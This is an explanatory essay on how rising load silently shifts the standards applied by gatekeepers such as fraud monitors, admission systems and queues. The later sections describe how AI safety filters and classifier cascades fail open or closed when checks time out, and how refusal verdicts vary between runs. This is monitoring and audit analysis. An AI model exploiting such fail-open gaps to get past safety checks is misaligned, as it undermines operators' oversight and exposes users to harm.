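# How capacity pressure changes the standards applied by automated gatekeepers

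## What it means for a standard to move with load

A gatekeeper is a person, rule or program that admits, refuses, flags or passes on the cases that reach it. Nightclub doormen and spam filters are gatekeepers. Banks use gatekeepers to flag payments that may be fraudulent, hospitals use them to allocate intensive-care beds, and AI companies use them to decide which requests a model should refuse. All of these sometimes receive more cases than they, or the people who check their work, can handle. The criterion they apply can then change even though nobody has rewritten it.

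A gatekeeper's *stated standard* is the criterion in its documentation, and its *applied standard* is the criterion its decisions actually follow. If an airline's rules allow cabin bags of up to 10 kilograms but staff at a crowded gate accept everything under 12 kilograms, the stated standard is 10 kilograms and the applied standard is 12. Many automated gatekeepers give each case a score between 0 and 1 and act on the cases above a *threshold*, the score at which the decision changes. They can make two kinds of error, a *miss*, as when a smoke detector stays silent during a fire, and a *false alarm*, as when burnt toast sets it off.

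*Capacity* is the number of cases that the staff, beds, computing power or money can handle in a given time. Two post-office clerks might serve 30 customers an hour. *Load* is the number of cases arriving or waiting, relative to that capacity, so 60 customers an hour is a heavy load for two clerks and a light one for ten. A *cap* is a maximum, such as the eight passengers a lift may carry. A *quota* is a number the gatekeeper must reach, such as the eleven players a school football team needs whether fifty pupils try out or fifteen.

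### Fixed and relative criteria

"Flag everything above 0.80" is a fixed criterion, because whether it catches a payment depends only on that payment's score. "Flag the top 200" is a relative criterion, because the result for one payment also depends on all the other payments that came in that day.

Suppose a bank's reviewers can examine 200 payments a day. Of all payments, 4% score above 0.73, 2% above 0.80 and 1% above 0.87. On a day with 10,000 payments, the reviewers can examine 2% of them, so the threshold is 0.80. On a day with 20,000, they can examine only 1%, and the threshold rises to 0.87. That day 400 payments score above 0.80, and half of them go through unexamined. If the bank insists on filling all 200 places on a day with 5,000 payments, the threshold falls to 0.73, and the reviewers hold up 100 payments that they would have left alone on a day with 10,000.

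| Payments that day | 200 as a share of them | Applied threshold | A payment scoring 0.84 | A payment scoring 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.73 | flagged | flagged |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.80 | flagged | passed |
| 20,000 | 1% | 0.87 | passed | passed |

No document has changed. However, the threshold falls to 0.73 only if there is a quota to fill. With a cap of 200 flags instead, and a preferred threshold of 0.80, the quiet day would produce 100 flags and the reviewers would have half the day free.

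In *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources*, Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues (2021) proved that if inspectors can examine a fraction *k* of arriving transactions, the best single threshold is the score that exactly that fraction exceeds. This is F⁻¹(1 − *k*), where F(*s*) is the share of transactions scoring *s* or less. Their threshold does not depend on volume, because they define capacity as a fraction. But a review team usually has a fixed number of hours. If it can handle a fixed number *n* of *N* transactions, then *k* is *n*/*N*, and the threshold rises as *N* grows.

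Where the limit is a cap, the threshold also depends on what the operator would choose if capacity were unlimited. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, compute that preferred threshold by weighing misses, false alarms and gaps between demographic groups. They then compute the threshold that capacity allows, and deploy whichever is higher. The capacity threshold was higher in over 80% of the configurations they tried. They chose the capacity limits themselves and ran the tests on three benchmark datasets, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in working systems. It does suggest that limited capacity can make an organisation use a higher threshold than the one it prefers.

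A fixed criterion gives less protection than it seems to. In the fixed-threshold policy that Hassanzadeh and colleagues analysed, the inspector takes a transaction only if its score is high enough and some capacity is left. If the bank keeps its threshold at 0.80 on the day with 20,000 payments, and they arrive evenly, the 200 places are gone by the middle of the day, and even a payment scoring 0.99 then passes uninspected. The same researchers tested thresholds that shift with the time of day and the number of inspections remaining. On a public set of more than a million online transactions, these came close to the best achievable result, obtained by waiting until the day ends and picking the highest scores. These are good reasons to let a threshold move, and *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) advises against one cutoff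 for all times.

A third kind of criterion falls between these two and is easy to misread in a settings file. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) expresses "flag the top 10%" as a threshold of 0.9, which is a percentile. The corresponding score cutoff shifts when the mix of cases changes, but if volume doubles with the same mix, the cutoff stays the same and the number of flags doubles. Anyone auditing a system with "0.9" in its configuration needs to find out whether it is a percentile or a score.

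### Stricter or more lenient

Canada's Express Entry system for skilled immigrants openly uses a relative standard. According to the *Express Entry Year-End Report 2020* from IRCC, the country's immigration department, officials rank candidates by score and invite them from the top down until they reach a number set in advance. IRCC's *Ministerial Instructions respecting invitations to apply for permanent residence* (2021) record that on January 7, 2021, this number was 4,750 for candidates with Canadian work experience, and the lowest score invited was 461. On February 13 the department invited 27,332 people from the same programme, and the cut-off fell to 75. Thevenot (2021), in *Canada invited every single CEC candidate in Saturday Express Entry draw*, reported that this round took in every eligible candidate in the pool, so 75 was simply the lowest score among them. The average score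 of those invited was 415. On March 18 the department invited 5,000 people, and IRCC put the lowest score at 449. A candidate with 300 points could have been invited in February but not in January or March.

The University of Texas at Austin has moved the other way, tightening its standard for automatic admission. State law ties automatic admission to 75% of the places for first-year students from Texas, and the university fills them by high-school class rank. In a letter to the state's education commissioner, the university's president, Hartzell (2024), listed the cuts: the top 9% in 2012, 7% in 2014, 8% in 2016, 6% from 2019, and 5% for students entering in 2026. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that applications had reached a record 73,000. The cut for 2027 is still 5%, according to the Texas Education Agency's *The University of Texas at Austin Automatic Admission Policy* (2025). A pupil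 just inside the top 8% of the class would have been admitted automatically in 2012 but would not be now. The law requires the university to give notice of the cut every year, so pupils at least know what rank they need.

Rising load raised the threshold both in Austin and at the imaginary bank, but with opposite effects on the people concerned. A university admits applicants who score above its threshold, so raising it shuts people out, whereas a fraud monitor investigates payments that score above its threshold, so raising it lets more suspicious payments through. Real gatekeepers have become more lenient in this way. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, penalised a bank for capping its alerts, and Huang (2011) found in *Lightened Scrutiny* that two US appeal courts overturned fewer civil rulings during a surge of unrelated cases.

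### Four changes that look alike in a chart

Operators usually monitor a gatekeeper by its decision rate, the share of cases it refuses, grants or flags. The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* shows that the share of initial asylum decisions granting protection peaked at 77% in the year to September 2022. It was 48% in the year to June 2025 and 38% a year later. Caseworkers may have become tougher, but other causes could produce much the same fall.

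A standard has moved if the same claim, on the same facts, would now get a different answer. This differs from a change in *case mix*, which means that different claims are arriving. Suppose officials grant 80% of claims from one country and 20% from another. With equal numbers from each, the overall rate is 50%. If the second country's share grows to three quarters, the rate falls to 35%, even though the standard hasn't changed. Huang raises the same problem about courts, where reversal rates drop without any change in standard if weak appeals multiply faster than strong ones. Load can also change the mix of cases decided without changing the mix that arrives. The Home Office lists resourcing and changes in which cases it handles first among the factors that can change its grant rate.

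Between 2024 and 2025, according to the Migration Observatory, the grant rate fell from 51% to 34% for Afghans, from 53% to 35% for Pakistanis and from 98% to 9% for Syrians. A change in the mix of nationalities cannot explain a fall within each nationality, but the claims themselves may also have changed. Syria's government collapsed in December 2024, so a Syrian's claim decided in 2025 rested on different facts from one decided a year earlier.

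Part of the British fall also has a published cause. Legislation in 2022 raised the standard of proof, and the Migration Observatory notes that the higher standard now covers most decisions. This is an *announced rule change*, which can be hard to spot in a chart if it reaches the caseload gradually. Some announced changes respond directly to load. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language technology, received about 17,000 papers in May 2026. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) limits the papers it reviews from October 2026 to the number its reviewers can handle. Each paper must bring a qualified reviewer or chair, and papers that bring none enter a lottery for the remaining capacity. A paper's chance of a review now depends openly on how many others arrive. A *declared relaxation* is a loosening of the standard under load that the operator announces,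 authorises and records.

The remaining possibility is *random variation*, in which the gatekeeper gives the same case different verdicts on different occasions with no change in load. AI systems often do this. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had one language model judge which of two fixed answers was better for each of 500 questions, then repeated the exercise with nothing altered. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the questions. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes shifted towards one side and 49 towards the other, so the shifts nearly cancelled out. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 settings of their sampling randomness. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one kind of response (refusal, partial answer or compliance).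 Even with the randomness set to zero, the figure was 5% to 12%, though some of this was noise from the model that labelled the responses.

Dedicated filters look steadier. In *BELLS-O* (2026), the detection rates of two such filters varied by only about 0.1 percentage points over five repeat runs, though Yorke's result shows that individual verdicts can change while the overall rate stays steady. The direction of the changes distinguishes a moved standard from noise, because noise changes borderline verdicts both ways and a raised threshold changes them all one way. The location of the changes is a poor guide, because both kinds occur mostly near the threshold. In Yorke's reruns, 43.4% of the tied questions changed outcome, against about 5% of those with a clear winner.

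### Why drift stays unseen

*Silent drift* is a change in the applied standard that nobody has announced or written into the stated standard. An auditor who compares the rule with the software will not find it, because the rule is "flag the top 200" and the software does exactly that. Huang points out that appeal courts with different caseloads could likewise keep citing identical standards of review while applying them with different rigour. He calls these differences "silent splits" and argues that the Supreme Court would not easily detect them through its usual way of choosing cases.

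Accuracy tests also miss the shift, because developers generally run them on stored cases with no queue waiting. Singh and colleagues' procedure, for example, computes miss and false-alarm rates on a validation set, a sample of past cases with known answers. A bank that uses it to measure its miss rate at a cutoff of 0.80 has not measured the rate at 0.87, the cutoff it uses on a busy day. A test of how well the model ranks payments won't reveal the shift either, because moving the cutoff doesn't change the ranking.

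The figures managers see may even improve. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and that 60 of those score above 0.80 and 40 above 0.87. On the ordinary day, with 10,000 payments, the reviewers open 200 files and find 60 frauds. On the day with 20,000 payments, they again open 200 files and find 80. They catch more frauds, and false alarms fall from 140 to 120, but the number of missed frauds triples from 40 to 120 and the share caught drops from 60% to 40%.

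The review system has no record of those 120. A flagged payment produces a file, a reviewer's finding and perhaps a report, but in the setting Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe, no one later reviews a transaction that the inspector passes over on arrival. The bank may learn of some frauds when customers complain, but it has no comparable signal for laundered money, because neither party to the payment wants attention.

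Drift towards strictness is more likely to be noticed than drift towards leniency, because the people it turns away know that they were turned away, though they can seldom prove that the standard changed. After the 2025 round of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, some researchers suspected that the organisers had rejected good papers for lack of room. The chairs replied in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that they had accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold, and that space had played a negligible role. This is good evidence that the cap was never reached, but weaker evidence about individual decisions, because the chairs had told the senior reviewers about the limit beforehand and a rejected author cannot check whether it influenced anyone.

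## Deciding how far a standard should depend on load

A standard can reasonably change with load. Admitting one case can leave no room for the next, and a gatekeeper that takes this into account will treat the same case differently on busy and quiet days. Before measuring how far a standard has moved, an auditor needs a benchmark for how far it should have moved.

In health economics, *Estimating the opportunity costs of bed‐days* values a hospital bed at the benefit that the next-best patient would have gained from it. Suppose the ward is full and this patient would have gained £12,000 worth of health, net of treatment costs, from a four-day stay. Each bed-day is then worth £3,000, so admitting someone for six days is justified only if they would gain at least £18,000 net. If the ward is half empty, the same person displaces nobody, so any gain above the cost of treatment justifies admission.

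### The price of joining a queue

*The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) works out this price for a queue at a single desk. Customers arrive at random, and the desk serves them at an average rate of μ per hour. The arrival rate divided by μ is ρ. Each customer gains R from being served and loses C for every hour spent waiting or at the desk. Anyone who leaves without joining gains and loses nothing.

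Suppose a desk serves μ = 10 customers an hour, service is worth R = £30 to each customer, and each hour in the system costs her C = £30. A service takes six minutes on average, so it costs everyone present £3. A newcomer who finds nine people in the system expects to wait through ten services, including her own, which costs her £30. She breaks even, and Naor assumes that she joins. With ten people ahead of her, she would expect to lose £3, so she leaves. If everyone reasons this way, customers join until there are Rμ/C = 10 people in the system.

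Her sum leaves out the people who arrive after her, who may wait six minutes longer because she is there. D'Andrea and Scarsini (2025), in *Strategic Queues with Priority Classes*, restate Naor's formula for the limit that is best for everyone together. It is the largest whole number *n* for which

[*n*(1 − ρ) − ρ(1 − ρⁿ)] / (1 − ρ)² ≤ Rμ/C.

The left-hand side equals 1 + (1 + ρ) + (1 + ρ + ρ²) + … with *n* terms, which is easier to check by hand. At ρ = 0.5, the first five terms add up to 8.06 and the first six to 10.03, so the best limit is 5. At ρ = 0.9, the first four add up to 9.05 and the first five to 13.14, so the best limit is 4. If nobody else ever came, ρ would be 0, every term would be 1, and the best limit would equal the selfish limit of 10.

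| Arrivals per hour | ρ | Best limit | Total gain per hour, limit of 10 | Total gain per hour, best limit | Total gain per hour, limit always 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | £120.10 | £120.50 | £120.00 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4 | £137.20 | £173.00 | £173.00 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2 | £29.70 | £214.30 | £195.50 |

With nine arrivals an hour, cutting the limit from 10 to 4 raises the share of people turned away from 5% to 16% but halves the average time in the system, from 28 minutes to 14. With twenty an hour, the long queue cancels nearly all the value of the service.

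The selfish limit takes no account of the arrival rate, and Naor thought that this alone threw "serious doubt" on it. A standard that ignores load is therefore suspect. However, the model supports only small changes in the standard. The load nearly doubles between the first and second rows of the table, and the best limit changes by one place. A desk that always kept a limit of 4 would lose about 50p an hour when trade was slow and nothing at ρ = 0.9. The fixed limit costs much, about 9% of the total, only when twice as many people arrive as the desk can serve. An operator who says that load forced a large change of standard should be able to show an overload on that scale, or explain why the costs differ from Naor's.

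It also matters who sets the limit. Naor showed that the desk can achieve the best limit by imposing it directly or by charging for entry. In this example, at ρ = 0.9, any charge above £15 and up to £18 would achieve it. But an agency that kept the money and cared only about revenue would charge £24, which would keep the queue from ever exceeding two. A fraud department has a similar reason to review too few cases if it pays for reviewers out of its own budget while other departments or customers bear the losses from missed fraud.

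### Keeping places for the cases that matter most

Naor's customers are all alike, so the desk only has to decide how many to let in. Real cases differ from one another. *A Queueing Reward System with Several Customer Classes* (Miller, 1968) gives a rule for accepting or rejecting customers when different classes bring different rewards. Telephone engineers use a simple version called trunk reservation. *Sharing within limits* (2018) describes it as keeping the "last k circuits" on a line for calls that take the direct route. *Loss networks* (Zachary and Ziedins, 2009) gives a more general form, in which the operator accepts a high-value call whenever any circuit is free and a low-value call only when more than *k* are free.

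In a simple example, ten reviewers each handle one case at a time, and cases cannot wait. In the time it takes to finish a case, four urgent cases and eight ordinary ones arrive on average. Without a reserve, the reviewers turn away 30% of both kinds. If they keep the last two free places for urgent cases, they turn away 6% of the urgent ones and 54% of the ordinary ones, and the average number of busy reviewers falls from 8.4 to 7.4. The reserve is worth having if an urgent case matters more than about twice as much as an ordinary one. With half as many arrivals, the reserve still raises the share of ordinary cases turned away from 4% to 15%.

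Zachary and Ziedins show that a small reserve is enough to give priority when capacity is large, and that the same reserve still works well when arrival rates change. This helps an auditor, because an operator can write down one number and leave it unchanged, and anyone can check it against the places free at the time. However, *Exponential penalty function control of loss networks* notes that this simple rule is no longer the best policy when some classes take up more capacity or stay longer than others.

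Reserving capacity for high-priority cases shifts the burden of a shortage onto lower-priority ones, and the shift can be large. In *A Conceptual Framework for Improving Critical Care Patient Flow and Bed Use*, a simulated hospital reserved its last free intensive-care bed for the most acute patients. Their average wait fell from 50 minutes to 19, while the wait for less acute patients rose from 83 minutes to more than four hours.

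Telephone networks also need a reserve to stop overload from causing more overload. A call that cannot take its direct route may use two links on a detour, which pushes other calls into detours of their own. *Metastability in Loss Networks with Dynamic Alternative Routing* (2020) shows that a network without a reserve can remain for a long time in a state where it blocks many calls, and that a suitable reserve prevents this. The reserve does not have to grow with the network.

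Computer servers can fall into a similar trap. An overloaded server answers slowly, so users give up and try again, which adds to the load. Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, which draws on his work at Amazon, describes how refusing some requests early lets the server finish the others while users are still waiting. The operator must choose which requests to refuse. Google's *Handling Overload* sorts them into four classes, from those whose failure would seriously affect users to those that can often fail without much harm. When a customer has used up its quota, Google's servers refuse its requests in one class only if they are already refusing those in every less critical class. An auditor can check the logs for violations, in which a customer's critical request was refused while a less critical one was accepted.

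An overloaded system has options besides refusing work. Among the systems that *Cap-and-Track* (2026) reviews, some drop work by business priority and one rejects it early based on predicted load, while Cap-and-Track itself stores refused work until there is room. Google also suggests giving an answer that takes less computation, such as by searching only a small part of the data. That may be harmless in a search engine, but a content filter that passes a document after reading a tenth of it has lowered its standard, and its result looks the same as that of a full check. A check that a gatekeeper openly skips is easier to audit than one it weakens, but the operator must still decide whether to let unchecked cases through (*failing open*) or keep them blocked (*failing closed*).

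### Setting a threshold when reviewers are scarce

Medical statisticians use a measure called *net benefit* to weigh misses against false alarms. The user first decides how many false alarms they would accept to find one real case. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) gives the example of nine false alarms for each real case, which corresponds to acting whenever the probability is at least *t* = 0.1. Each real case found then adds 1 to the total, and each false alarm subtracts *t*/(1 − *t*), which is one ninth in this example. Researchers usually divide the total by the number of cases, but for a single day the undivided total is easier to read.

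The imaginary bank from the previous section can open 200 files a day. On its busy day 20,000 payments arrive, 400 of them score above 0.80, and 120 of those are fraudulent. If the bank accepts nine false alarms per fraud, its choices compare as follows.

| Policy on the busy day | Files opened | Frauds found | False alarms | Net benefit, in frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enough reviewers to open everything above 0.80 | 400 | 120 | 280 | 88.9 |
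| Raise the threshold to 0.87 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 66.7 |
| Keep 0.80 and stop when the 200 places run out | 200 | 60 | 140 | 44.4 |

Raising the threshold is much better than letting the review places run out, but much worse than having enough reviewers. Even if the bank responds as well as it can, the shortage that day harms it as much as 22 frauds would.

Hoessly (2026) explains in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that flagging is better than doing nothing when the share of real cases among those flagged exceeds *t*. Auditors can use the same comparison as a quick check on the 200 payments between 0.80 and 0.87 that the bank leaves unopened. Forty of them, or 20%, are fraudulent, which is twice the 10% at which the bank said it would act. If the bank left them unopened by choice, it would be willing to accept fewer than four false alarms for each fraud caught.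 So the higher threshold reflects a lack of reviewers, and the bank shouldn't describe it as a change in its appetite for risk.

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the benefit that remains under a shortage the *realized net benefit*, and give formulas for computing it before a hospital starts using a model. An operator can set the cutoff by taking the higher of the preferred threshold and the capacity threshold, as Singh, Kalita and Singh did, and can use the realized net benefit to work out how much benefit is lost to the shortage. In one of the 2023 cases, a hospital has three free intensive-care beds and cannot add more, which is an absolute constraint. In another, the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Under this relative constraint, it recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive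 carries a higher penalty.

Overtime can give the bank extra capacity, much as a convertible bed does for a hospital. Suppose that overtime doubles the cost of a false alarm. If the bank opened the other 200 files, it would find 40 frauds and raise 160 false alarms, for a net benefit of 40 − 160 × 2/9, or about 4. The gain is small but positive, so the bank should use its overtime before it changes the threshold.

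These calculations treat a day as one batch. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, apply the same reasoning to each post on a platform where software screens posts and people review some of them. Suppose a post has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case leaving it up causes a loss of 10 an hour, and a 70% chance of being harmless, in which case removing it causes a loss of 2 an hour. The expected loss is 3 an hour if the post stays up and 1.4 an hour if the platform removes it. Without a review, the platform should therefore remove it, and the expected loss over a ten-hour life is 14. Their rule sends the post to a reviewer if this loss, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. With a weight of 1, the post gets a review if 13 or fewer are waiting.

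Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed thresholds, the usual practice, send reviewers too many borderline posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones. They also prove that if a platform relies on software alone, or on people alone, its average loss compared with the best its capacity allows can grow in proportion to the longest time a post stays in view. Under their rule, the loss grows only with the square root of that time. The result depends on reviewers always recognising harm, which real reviewers don't. An operator can simulate thresholds, as *QUEST* (2021) did for content moderation, before trying them on its own queues.

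### Standards that load should not move

These calculations assume that better service for others can outweigh a wrong decision about one person. Many people would reject that assumption for some decisions. A court cannot convict on weaker evidence just because its list is full, and a crane rated for five tonnes can't safely lift six just because lorries are queuing. A bank may not pay someone on a sanctions list just because its reviewers have gone home. On this view, the standard should stay the same, and a shortage should be met with more capacity or a longer wait.

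Naor's conditions support part of this objection. He required a common good that someone could maximise, for instance because people's gains and losses can be added together and redistributed. He also required that the operator be free to turn people away. Neither condition holds for an asylum seeker with a valid claim. Shorter waits for other applicants do not make up for a wrongful refusal, and the state has no right to refuse a valid claim to shorten its queue.

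The model can also show how much capacity a fixed standard requires. Suppose everyone the desk turns away loses £30, rather than nothing as Naor assumed. Admitting a person is now worth £60 more than refusing them, before counting the wait, and at ρ = 0.9 the best limit rises from 4 to 6. A longer queue is worth tolerating when refusal does more harm, and if the operator may never refuse anyone, everyone has to wait. With nine arrivals an hour, people spend an average of one hour in the system. With nine and a half, they spend two hours, and with ten or more the queue grows without end. An organisation that declares a standard fixed therefore commits itself to keeping capacity above demand, with some room to spare. Google similarly expects its teams to provide enough capacity for all expected traffic in the two most critical classes.

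Defenders of flexible standards reply that keeping a threshold fixed doesn't add reviewers. In the bank's table, keeping the threshold at 0.80 without adding staff gave the worst of the three results. Some cases also can't wait, such as a patient who cannot breathe. This is a good reply when the operator can neither hold cases nor add capacity, but a weaker one when the operator hasn't tried either.

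A flexible standard can remove the pressure to add capacity. Yanacek warns that if a server sheds load at about the same level of processor use that should trigger extra machines, it may never trigger them, because the shedding keeps use low. Likewise, a review team that raises its threshold whenever files pile up will always clear its queue by the end of the day, and its manager will see no reason to hire. An operator should therefore work out the losses the shortage causes, even when adjusting the standard is the right response for the day.

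Some studies have estimated the harm caused by limited capacity. *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* put the yearly loss from a shortage of laboratory staff for one medical test at £808,746, which a health service can compare with the cost of hiring. In the simulations in *Managing admission and discharge processes in intensive care units*, cutting a unit from 35 beds to 30 led to about seven more deaths when the admission policy aimed to save lives and more than eleven when it aimed to protect income. Hospitals can also add capacity without new buildings. In the simulated hospital that reserved its last bed, moving departing patients to a ward within an hour shortened waits about as much as adding one or two beds.

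Legal duties, rights and safety limits should therefore stay fixed, and operators should handle extra load by adding capacity or letting waiting times grow. Other criteria may move, but only as far as the consequences justify. The decision is harder when the law sets a duty but leaves the threshold to the operator, as with a bank's monitoring for suspicious payments. FinCEN's penalty against a bank that capped its alerts suggests that such an operator should not assume a staff shortage will excuse it.

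### What to write down

The benchmark should be written before the overload begins, because after that people can make almost any change look necessary. It lists every criterion the gatekeeper uses and gives each one a permitted range, a trigger and a fallback for when the limit of the range is reached. The imaginary bank's benchmark might look like this.

| Criterion | Permitted range | Trigger for moving | When that is not enough |
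|---|---|---|---|
| Score at which a reviewer opens a payment | 0.80 to 0.87 | Expected work exceeds regular hours and overtime | Borrow reviewers from another team |
| Lowest score that can use the day's last 20 reviews | 0.95 | Only 20 reviews remain | Hold payments above 0.95 overnight |
| Checks a reviewer completes before clearing a payment | Fixed | None | The payment waits |
| Match with a sanctions list | Fixed | None | The payment waits |

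The first row follows from the earlier sums. The bank uses overtime before changing the threshold because the unopened files are worth opening even at double the cost. The threshold can rise no higher than 0.87 because the bank hasn't worked out what it would miss above that. On a day with 30,000 payments, a limit of 200 reviews would push the threshold past 0.87, so the rule requires more people. The second row holds some reviews in reserve, as in the telephone example, so that a payment scoring 0.99 late in the day can still be reviewed.

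The triggers for changing a standard under load need to be numbers. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example, a program that manages requests to an AI service. The program combines the provider's load, the length of the queue and the slowest response times into one severity score. Above 0.45 it starts to delay requests that need a lot of computation, above 0.65 it refuses requests likely to need the longest answers, and above 0.80 it also refuses those likely to need long answers. It never refuses requests likely to need short answers. Yuan and colleagues chose these values for tests against a simulated provider, so another operator would need its own, but anyone reading the rule can tell what should happen at a severity of 0.7.

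The trigger should measure the amount of work, which the number of cases often doesn't reflect. Google found that "queries per second" was a poor guide to load because some queries used far more resources than others and the amounts changed over time, so it switched to measuring processor time. The equivalent for human reviewers is minutes of work. A hundred simple card payments may take less time to review than five company accounts with owners in several countries.

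The document should also state the trade-off behind each range, such as nine false alarms per fraud, and name the person who approved it. That person should answer for missed cases as well as the review budget. Someone responsible only for the budget would, like the revenue-maximizing toll collector in Naor's model, have an incentive to set a standard that doesn't serve everyone affected. The operator's overload rules should cover how it announces and ends a relaxation.

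An auditor can then judge a change by its cause as well as its size. If the bank uses a threshold of 0.87 on a day with 10,000 payments and a full team of reviewers, it has broken its rule because nothing triggered the change, even though 0.87 is within the permitted range.

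## Tracing how server load reaches an AI system's verdict

Someone types a question into a company's chatbot. A safety filter checks the question, a language model writes an answer, and a filter checks the answer. These steps run on servers that many other people are using at the same time, and their requests can affect the verdict in several ways. The filter may run out of time. A first check that uses little compute may pass fewer requests to a second check that uses more. The operator may switch to a smaller model, allow less reasoning or check only some of the traffic. Even with the same model and settings, the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, which can slightly change the result.

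Some of these mechanisms are better supported by evidence than others. Companies document what happens when a filter runs out of time, and experiments show the effect of adding numbers in a different order. Experiments also show how a smaller budget or a weaker model affects accuracy, but they don't show that any working service makes those changes when it is busy.

### When the check runs out of time

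A slow filter keeps every user waiting, so operators give it a time limit. They must then choose whether a check that runs out of time lets the request through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed).

Microsoft's filter for the OpenAI models it hosts fails open. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* said that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". The wording was almost the same in November 2025. The unfiltered reply arrives with code 200, meaning success. The only sign of trouble is an error object in the `content_filter_results` field, and Microsoft advises customers to check for it. The 2025 page gave the field's name without the final "s", so an auditor should confirm that the customer's software looks for the name the service returns.

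Google's filter, Model Armor, also fails open in one common setup. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, requests continue unscreened when the filter is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error. In blocking mode, however, customers still get an error for a configuration problem, such as one with their quota. A busy period could therefore produce unscreened answers or visible errors, depending on which limit it hits first. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool company Promptfoo, notes that a normal answer doesn't prove that screening happened. It recommends counting skipped and failed checks separately from clean results.

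Auditors cannot distinguish a check that failed to run from one that ran and found nothing if the software records both in the same way. In OpenAI's Guardrails library, a check that fails to run returns `tripwire_triggered=False` by default, as if it had found nothing. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", although it fails open, and offers a stricter "Fail-Secure Mode" that raises an error. Auditors should therefore test what a mode does rather than rely on its name.

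*PolicyGuard* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its filter looks for confidential data in the prompts programmers send to AI coding tools, and it blocks a prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns an error or gives an unreadable answer. The reasoning is that nobody can undo a leak, whereas a blocked prompt only inconveniences a programmer.

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 1% of good ones when it finishes its check. On a quiet day 0.1% of checks time out, and on a busy day 4% do. If the monitor fails open, it misses every bad request whose check times out and 5% of the other bad requests. On the busy day it therefore misses 4% + 0.05 × 96%, or 8.8%, of bad requests.

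| Checks that time out | Bad requests missed, failing open | Good requests refused, failing open | Bad requests missed, failing closed | Good requests refused, failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| 4% | 8.8% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

On the busy day, the monitor becomes more lenient if it fails open and much stricter if it fails closed. Tests on stored examples will give 95% and 1% on both days.

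Failing closed also does more harm than it may seem to. Nobody has examined a request whose check timed out, so it is no more likely to be bad than any other. If one request in 1,000 is bad, failing closed refuses 999 good requests for every bad one it stops. *PolicyGuard* compares the harm of a leak with the harm of an interruption, but an operator also needs to know how common leaks are. Blocking is right if one leak does more harm than the interruptions needed to prevent it.

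An operator can set different rules for different actions. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a proposed design for supervising AI agents, blocks high-risk actions after a time-out and puts them first in line for an audit. It may let lower-risk actions through, but it must log them. Repeated time-outs switch the whole system into a restricted mode. *HydroJEV* (2026) screens data from water networks for faults and cyber-attacks. If its fast first check fails to run, it always sends the case to a slower reviewer rather than treating it as harmless. This keeps the standard steady, but if overload caused the failure, the reviewer gets extra work at a bad time.

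### Which checks time out

Time-outs may affect good and bad requests differently, which the table does not account for. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that stops users of a web application from reaching other people's data. It decides most requests with quick rules and sends the rest down a slower path that can involve a language model. In a test with 300 simultaneous requests, a tenth took the slower path. The median request took 28 milliseconds, but those that went to the language model typically took about two seconds. The application handled 232 requests a second without the guard and 42 with it.

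If a guard like this had a one-second limit, nearly all the time-outs would fall on the requests that most needed careful checking. Suppose the monitor in the table sends 10% of requests to a slow check, including every bad request it normally catches. If 4% of all requests time out, all during the slow check, then 40% of the slow checks fail. A monitor that fails open would then miss 43% of bad requests, compared with 8.8% if the time-outs were spread evenly across all requests. The overall time-out rate is the same in both cases, so an operator should count time-outs separately at each stage.

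Typical response times can also hide a rise in time-outs. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a guard whose response times barely changed as traffic rose from 5 to 50 requests a second. Ninety percent of checks finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds, well under the 100-millisecond target. The guard is fast partly because its model outputs a single token, meaning allow or block, and partly because it rejects overlong prompts, 2.1% of the total, before processing them. But those times cover only the fastest 90% of checks, and time-outs could rise from 0.1% to 4% entirely within the slowest 10%. Plotting the share of checks that exceed the time limit would reveal such a rise.

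### When a cheap check chooses what the expensive one sees

Running a capable model on every request is expensive, so many operators use a *cascade*. A cheap classifier scores all the traffic and passes only some of it to a better, more expensive one. The first classifier can pass on only as much as the second can handle.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that the AI company Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. The first stage is a *probe*, a very small classifier that uses the numbers the model already produces as it writes. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines its score with the probe's. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used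 3.5% as much computing power as the company's previous one.

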